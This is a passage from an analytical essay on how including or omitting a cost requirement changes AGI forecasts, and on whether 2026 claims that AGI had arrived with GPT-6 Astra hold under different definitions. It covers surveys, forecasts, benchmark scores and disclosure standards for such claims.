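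The way a question is asked can affect forecast dates as much as its content. Grace and colleagues gave all respondents the same definition of HLMI, but asked half for the year by which it would have a given probability of arriving, and the other half for the probability that it would arrive by a given year. The first half gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years, and the second half gave it a 50% chance within 34.

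An older survey left out cost. In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked about 170 people when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The median answer for a 50% chance was 2040. In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, which included the cost clause, the answer was 2061, 21 years later.

The 21-year difference can't be attributed to the clause, because the surveys also differed in other ways. Müller and Bostrom asked about most professions and a typical human, while AI Impacts asked about every task and required machines to do better than workers. Many of Müller and Bostrom's respondents came from conferences on AGI and the philosophy of AI, whereas AI Impacts surveyed authors at two large machine-learning conferences. Müller and Bostrom also asked only for years at given probabilities, the version of the question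 that produced dates 17 years earlier in the 2023 survey.

If cost explains the whole difference and prices fall 3.4-fold a year, a 21-year delay means the first human-level system would cost more than a hundred billion times as much as a person. But the respondents in 2016 had no market for language models to learn from and may have expected prices to fall much more slowly. If they thought only of hardware, improving 1.3-fold a year, a starting cost of about 250 times a person's would be enough to explain the delay. It isn't clear from the comparison which rate they expected.

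A cleaner test would ask two random halves of one sample the same question, but omit the words "and more cheaply" for one half. Grace and colleagues already split their respondents at random to compare the two forms of question, so the same method could test the clause.

### What current forecasts count

Current forecasts use several milestones, and most come without a limit based on wages.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Date | Limit on cost |
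|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers (2023) | HLMI | 50% by 2047 | Cheaper than workers |
| Survey of AI researchers (2023) | FAOL | 50% by 2116 | Cheaper than workers |
| Metaculus and Manifold, combined (December 2025) | AGI | 50% by 2030 | None in Metaculus's main question |
| AI Futures Project (November 2026) | AI replaces a company's AI researchers | Likely in 2027 | Affordable for the company |
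| AI Futures Project (November 2026) | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | A share of US computing |
| Dwarkesh Patel (November 2026) | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 | None given |
| Ege Erdil (November 2026) | Full automation | Median of 2040 | None given |

The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive. This is roughly when a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than keep the best human team in the world and have no AI. The older version of this milestone, in AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, explicitly required the system to be cheap enough to run many copies. The newer definition includes cost implicitly, because a company wouldn't make that trade if it could afford only a few copies. Each copy can still cost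 many times a researcher's salary if the company has enough computing.

METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate influenced the update most. Lifland and colleagues attribute a 1.7-fold speedup to AI and extend that trend in several ways, which gives dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. That spread of about sixteen months is close to the time a system that starts at 27 times the human cost would take to match it if it got ten times cheaper every year. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the group, had given only a 50% chance of reaching this milestone before 2029.

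The AI Futures Project's December 2025 post gives the combined estimate from Metaculus, a forecasting site, and Manifold, a prediction market. Metaculus's main AGI question, opened in 2020, requires a single system that passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test, assembles a complicated model car from instructions, and does well on tests of knowledge and programming. The question doesn't limit the system's cost, so AI Impacts' ten-billion-dollar machine could qualify. Assembling the car takes a capable robot, so that requirement could delay the date more than a cost limit would.

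The same post describes forecasting AGI by extrapolating AI companies' revenue, a method that accounts for price from the start. Revenue was about $20 billion and growing 4.1-fold a year. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $100 trillion, close to the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. Customers pay only for AI they find worth the price, so revenue can't reach that level while AI is too expensive for most work. But the AI Futures Project says it is unclear how much revenue would indicate AGI.

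In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. He expects the first step to lead to the second because automated research would fit years of progress into one. On this view, automated research would at first only need to be cheap enough for one lab to afford. The rapid progress that followed would then make expert-level AI cheaper as well as more capable.

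Erdil's median date for full automation, 2040, is thirteen years after the AI Futures Project expects AI researchers to be replaceable. If cost alone explained the gap and prices fell 3.4-fold a year, the first system would have to cost about eight million times as much as a person. The reason Erdil gives is that a software-only singularity is unlikely. The milestones also differ. The AI Futures Project's milestones concern research and white-collar work. Patel reports the 2040 date without defining "full automation", but the phrase normally includes physical work, and Erdil expects robots to be folding laundry and doing other simple tasks by the end of 2027.

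A cost requirement can explain less than half of the widest disagreements between forecasts. If the first capable system costs 10 to 1,000 times as much as a person, and that cost falls 3.4- to 10-fold a year, the requirement delays the forecast date by one to 5.6 years. If the system is already as cheap as a person, there is no delay. The two forms of the survey question give dates 17 years apart, and the forecasts from Erdil and the AI Futures Project are about 13 years apart.

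For people who expect human-level AI very soon, the same few years make a larger relative difference. Suppose AI can do all cognitive work by the end of 2027, but at 1,000 times the cost of a person. If that cost falls 3.4-fold each year, it reaches human cost in the middle of 2033. Two forecasters could then agree completely about the technology, yet one would say "2027" and the other "2033", depending on their definition. An employer who wants to know when AI will compete with staff would need the second date.

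## Which claims that AGI has arrived hold under which definition

In 2026, OpenAI's president, Nvidia's chief executive, four academics writing in *Nature* and the research firm Forrester all said that AGI had arrived or was arriving. None of them based the claim on a comparison of the AI's cost with a person's.

### "Welcome to the AGI era"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a briefing for reporters with the words "Welcome to the AGI era," according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He also said, "For me personally, I do think we're there," as TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026) reports. But he left it to readers to decide whether Astra qualified as AGI.

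Brockman gave no test for AGI, which he called a "gray, fuzzy thing" (Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he said the real question was whether a system can learn from its users and adapt to their needs. He guessed that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold. Fortune (2026) reports that he linked the start of the AGI era to computer use, the ability to operate ordinary software as a person does. In April, he had predicted an AGI with uneven skills that could still do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer (StationLM, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*). None of these descriptions includes a price, so they are closest to an any-cost definition.

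Reports disagree about whether Jensen Huang used a formal definition when he said AGI had arrived. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) says he used the one in OpenAI's charter, "systems generally smarter than humans," but the charter refers to economically valuable work. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) treats the "smarter" wording as a separate OpenAI definition and quotes the evaluation expert Rebecca Johnson, who asked which humans it referred to and what the systems were supposed to be smarter at.

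On September 6, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived" and credited Astra, but he didn't define the term. He had made a similar claim in March to the podcaster Lex Fridman, who had proposed testing whether an AI could start a technology company and grow it until it was worth $1 billion, according to Fortune (2026). On an earnings call between the two claims, Huang called the AGI milestone senseless and said AGI had already arrived for certain tasks, TechSpot reports.

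The AI critic Gary Marcus replied within hours that Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" for his claim that AGI had arrived. Marcus also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive, according to Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February, and Huang's post promised another 400,000 Nvidia chips. A financial interest is a reason to ask for evidence, but it doesn't make the claim false.

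Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* uses the firm's August 2025 criteria, which define AGI as AI that learns new skills, collaborates and builds its own software tools. Forrester thinks Astra has just reached the first of four stages, "competent AGI." But a system at that stage works effectively only within a specific domain and under close supervision, so it wouldn't count as general under most other definitions.

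### The *Nature* comment

The most carefully argued claim came in February 2026, seven months before Astra, when Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks wrote in a *Nature* comment that language models already have general intelligence. They started from a common definition, a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do" (quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*).

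Their main argument is that it would be unfair to require a machine to know everything or master every field, since no person does. They described three levels of evidence. The lowest is ordinary conversation, the middle includes gold-medal results in academic olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and the highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. They judged that leading models had reached the lower two and that few humans ever reach the highest.

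Chen and colleagues explicitly left cost out of their definition of general intelligence. Erika Johnson, writing for their university, reports that they regard speed, efficiency and profitability as possible outputs of general intelligence, not as defining qualities. They also rejected the objection that models need far more examples than children do. They wrote that someone who took ten years to become a chess master plays just as well as someone who took one year.

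The chess example works for a single skill but less well for general intelligence. Someone who needs ten years to learn each skill can master only five in a fifty-year career, so slow learning limits how many things a person can do. It limits AI less, because a developer can train a model on many skills at once and copy the result. But slow learning still matters when a job requires something the developer didn't train the model to do.

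Philosophers raised other objections on Daily Nous. Daniel Story noted that the comment defines general intelligence by what humans can do, then dismisses the demand for a body as human-centered bias. Tim Maudlin argued that a large enough look-up table would also meet the definition, which is Block's old objection to judging intelligence by output alone. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, criticizes the comment for shifting from "general intelligence" to "AGI." The shift matters for cost because people can easily accept that a model is generally intelligent without accepting that it has reached a milestone for replacing workers.

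### The contract that put a price on AGI

For several years, a lot of money depended on the meaning of AGI, because Microsoft, OpenAI's largest early investor, had a license to OpenAI's technology that excluded anything counting as AGI. According to the journalist Jeremy Kahn, the contract defined AGI as a system capable of generating $100 billion in profits. The exclusion gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute it.

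In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. In 2026, they replaced the AGI trigger in their agreement with a fixed term, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026). When a reporter asked Brockman whether he was formally declaring AGI, he said the word no longer had anything to do with the Microsoft agreement and was now more of a mission-level or spiritual concept.

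Although both involve money, the profit threshold differs from a cost clause because profit depends on the price the seller can charge as well as on what the AI costs to run. Suppose a person does a job for $240, and an AI does it for $24 of computing. If competitors force the seller to charge $25, the seller earns $1 per job and needs 100 billion jobs to make $100 billion. If the seller has no competitors and charges $200, it earns $176 per job and needs only about 570 million jobs. The AI's capability and running cost are the same in both cases.

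The two tests can conflict, because a higher price brings the seller closer to the profit threshold but makes the AI a worse bargain for employers. At $25, the AI costs the buyer about a tenth as much as a worker does, and at $200 it costs five-sixths as much. If a lab gave away a human-level model, it might never profit from it, although the model would easily meet a human-cost definition.

A company can also make $100 billion in profit without building anything intelligent. Roytburg reports that Nvidia had revenue of $96 billion in one quarter of 2026, mostly from a boom in demand for its products. At a profit margin of just 30%, it would make $100 billion in under a year.

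### The verdicts

Brockman's and Huang's claims are both about Astra, so most of the same evidence applies to them. Astra fails the strictest human-cost definition, HLMI, regardless of its price, because HLMI includes physical work. A looser version might require only that AI do most office work for no more than a worker costs, but the public figures aren't enough to tell whether Astra meets it. According to TechRepublic, OpenAI says that Astra outperforms its predecessor on software engineering at about 57% less per completed task. But if the predecessor cost three times as much as a person, Astra would still cost about 1.3 times as much as a person. The best direct comparison with people is on ARC Prize's games, where Astra cost about ten times as much as people per solved game.

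The economist Basil Halperin looks for signs of AGI in real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation. Roytburg reports Halperin's rule of thumb that each extra percentage point of economic growth should add about one point to real rates. If investors expected AI to raise growth to 10%, real rates would be near 10%. They are far below that, and Astra barely moved them. This evidence reflects the economic effects investors expect, so it bears mainly on human-cost definitions. A brilliant AI that was too expensive to use would not affect interest rates.

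Astra has a better chance of qualifying as AGI under definitions that ignore cost. It may well match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, as DeepMind's "Competent AGI" requires, but nobody has tested it on a representative set of tasks. It probably fails Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, which requires lasting memory. Forrester notes that what Astra learned during the ARC games disappeared when the run ended. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark covers the kind of work its charter definition is about, but TechRepublic points out that the launch materials left out GDPval.

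Under efficiency definitions, whether AGI has arrived depends on which resource is measured. Astra needed fewer moves than people on the ARC games, though only with OpenAI's own harness. It did far worse by the standard of the AGI researcher Joscha Bach. According to Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Bach holds that a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to read the whole internet or use vast computing power on simple questions.

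| Claim | Human-cost | Any-cost | Efficiency | Deciding evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brockman: the AGI era has begun, perhaps with Astra | Fails HLMI; unproven for office work | Plausible for most cognitive tasks; unproven | Passes on moves; not shown for data or computation | Ten times the human cost per solved ARC game; no GDPval score |
| Huang: AGI has arrived with Astra | Same | Same; his March test is also unmet | Same | The same evidence; no AI has built a $1 billion company |
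| Chen and colleagues: language models already have general intelligence | Not shown; they reject the test | Holds for broad competence, not for almost all tasks | Fails | A month later, the best model scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3 |
| Forrester: Astra is "competent AGI" | Not shown, since supervision costs money | Holds only under Forrester's own criteria | Partly, because the learning lasts one session | Forrester requires close supervision |

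The *Nature* comment therefore has the strongest case of the four if "general intelligence" means broad competence. The 0.5% score is a problem if the term means competence at almost all human cognitive tasks, since members of the public completed 42% of their attempts at the public games. Astra largely removed that particular problem within seven months.

Musser reports an even older claim, by Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, that AGI arrived with the first large language models because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things. This claim holds under a still weaker definition, which separates generality from skill, so a system can be general and still do most things badly. That makes it a poor definition of *human-level* AI, whatever the system costs.

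### Failures that a lower price wouldn't fix

One way to separate problems of cost from other problems is to imagine that the AI is free. If it still wouldn't meet the definition, then the claim that AGI has arrived doesn't hold even without the cost clause.

Much of the case against Astra survives this test. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), a review by an organization of AGI researchers, collects the scores that OpenAI reported at launch. Astra got 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. On tests of agents and workplace tasks, it did much less well:

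| Test | Astra's score |
|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 (operating computer software) | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | 57.9% |
| AutomationBench | 41.4% |

These scores are from September, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released stronger models since. They also don't show how people would do on the same tasks. But they are hard to reconcile with Brockman's April description of an AI that can do almost any intellectual task on a computer. Making tokens free wouldn't change the scores, and a company reporting its own launch results has little reason to limit what it spends on the tests.

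Reliability is another problem. Huxiu reports that Astra can work on its own for 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but for only 70 minutes at 80%. An employer who needs the higher rate can therefore hand over tasks only about a tenth as long. But skilled professionals succeeded in only 62% of their attempts at one set of METR's tasks, so an 80% requirement may demand more than employers get from their staff.

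Extra spending can sometimes make up for poor reliability. If Astra has a 50% chance of completing a 12-hour task, three independent attempts give an 87.5% chance of at least one success. For a buyer who can reliably check whether an attempt succeeded, the problem is then cost.

Poor judgment is harder to fix with money. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents worked as researchers for six days with budgets of $3,000. They reviewed the literature, wrote code and ran experiments, but they kept pursuing weak hypotheses, and reviewers rejected their papers. The agents weren't expensive, since $3,000 would pay for only 50 hours of a researcher's time at $60 an hour. Huxiu reports that an AI running a small shop in San Francisco fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave without question and lost $62,000 in four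 months. Cheaper tokens wouldn't have saved the shop unless most of that loss was spent on computing.

A cost clause does account for human supervision. Halperin asked GPT-5.6 to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours. At $60 an hour, his time would cost $180, probably far more than the tokens. Under an any-cost definition that allows human help, this would count as a success. A human-cost definition would include his three hours in the cost. The system would not qualify as HLMI regardless of cost, because HLMI requires machines to work unaided.

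### Scores and prices that don't belong together

A claim can mislead even when every number in it is correct, for example by pairing the score from an expensive run with the price of a cheaper one. The preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 88% on ARC-AGI-1 at an estimated $20,000 per puzzle and 76% at $200. Combining the 88% with the $200 would give $227 per solved puzzle, when the true figure was about $22,700.

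The size of the error depends on how different the runs were. The AGI Society's review cites Astra's 99.9% on the ARC games and its use of fewer moves than people on 96% of levels. Those results come from two runs at different effort settings, but the run that supplied the move count still scored 98.6%, so the error is small. A different harness can make the error much larger. TechRepublic reports that Nvidia got 100% on the same test by adding memory and tools to Claude Opus 5, which scored roughly 30% without them. Someone who buys Opus 5 at its ordinary price doesn't get the system that scored 100%.

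Crediting a released model with the results of a stronger, unreleased one is also misleading. Within days of Brockman's and Huang's statements, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The AGI Society warns against crediting Astra with the solution, because a more capable internal model produced the proof and Astra then formalized and verified it.

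The proof is still good evidence of what AI can do when cost is ignored. It supports the claim that AI has reached the highest of the three levels in the *Nature* comment, a level Chen and colleagues hadn't thought necessary for AGI. But the proof came from an internal model that customers can't buy, so Astra's price of $50 per million output tokens doesn't apply to it. Without knowing what the proof cost, nobody can say whether the system behind it meets a human-cost definition.

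### What a credible claim should disclose

Anyone who announces human-level AI should give at least the following information:

- **The definition**, including whether it has a cost clause and whether it covers physical work. Ideally, the claimant should publish it before the test, as Forrester did.
- **The cost per accepted result**, counting failed attempts and the time people spend on checking and supervision.
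- **The human baseline**, including who the people were, how often they succeeded and what they were paid.
- **The setup**, meaning the exact model, effort setting, harness and tools, and any human help. The score and the cost should come from the same run.

The second item can reverse a claim. Suppose a company announces that its AI does a bookkeeping task for $5, while a bookkeeper charges $30. If the AI succeeds 70% of the time and each attempt costs $20 to check, an accepted result costs ($5 + $20) ÷ 0.7, or about $36, which is more than the bookkeeper charges even though the company's $5 price is accurate.

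The choice of human baseline can change the impression just as much. TechRepublic compares Astra's 99.9% on the ARC games with 48% for the average human tester, which makes Astra look about twice as good as people. ARC Prize states that humans can solve 100% of the games, and by that baseline Astra looks about equal to people.

Brockman accepts part of this list. He told reporters that price per token is no longer a sensible measure and that customers want "the price per task." OpenAI could apply this measure to its claim about the AGI era by publishing Astra's price per accepted task next to what people charge for the same work.

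### The charge of moved goalposts

Supporters of these claims can object that critics demand low costs only after AI has passed their earlier tests. Forrester makes the broader charge that independent critics are moving the standard for AGI toward superintelligence. It says that Marcus helped write the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues but then shifted to a harder list of ten tasks.

The dates don't support the charge as it applies to cost. AI Impacts asked in 2014 whether a ten-billion-dollar machine would count as human-level, when no AI could do anything like a full human job. Grace separated the any-cost and human-cost meanings in 2015, and the 2016 survey of researchers already required machines to work "more cheaply." The idea that intelligence means succeeding within limited resources goes back at least to 1976, when Newell and Simon included limits on speed and complexity.

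Forrester also seems to have Marcus's two standards in the wrong order. Marcus and the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage published the ten tasks in December 2024 as part of a bet, and the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues came out in October 2025. Forrester has a point that some of the tasks go beyond human level, since Roytburg's examples include writing an Oscar-caliber screenplay, which very few well-educated adults could do. But those examples don't include a cost requirement.

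Hardly any of the prominent replies to Brockman and Huang relied on cost. Marcus asked for evidence and a definition. Halperin complained about having to supervise the AI. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales predicted in Information Age that people would find trivial tasks that an eight-year-old can do but Astra can't. Bach's objection came closest to a cost argument, but he was talking about data and computation, not wages.

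The charge is stronger against ARC Prize, which began reporting a cost with every score in 2025, just after o3's expensive result in December 2024. But Chollet had already defined intelligence as a kind of efficiency in 2019. And when Astra exceeded the foundation's written spending limit, ARC Prize published the score anyway, which made the test easier to pass.

The idea of a cost requirement is old, but neither Nilsson's employment test nor OpenAI's charter ever included one, so anyone who accepted either in 2020 and now rejects Astra because of its price has changed their standard. People who announce AGI can also change their standards. Huang accepted a test involving a $1 billion company in March, called the milestone senseless over the summer, and declared it reached in September without applying any test.
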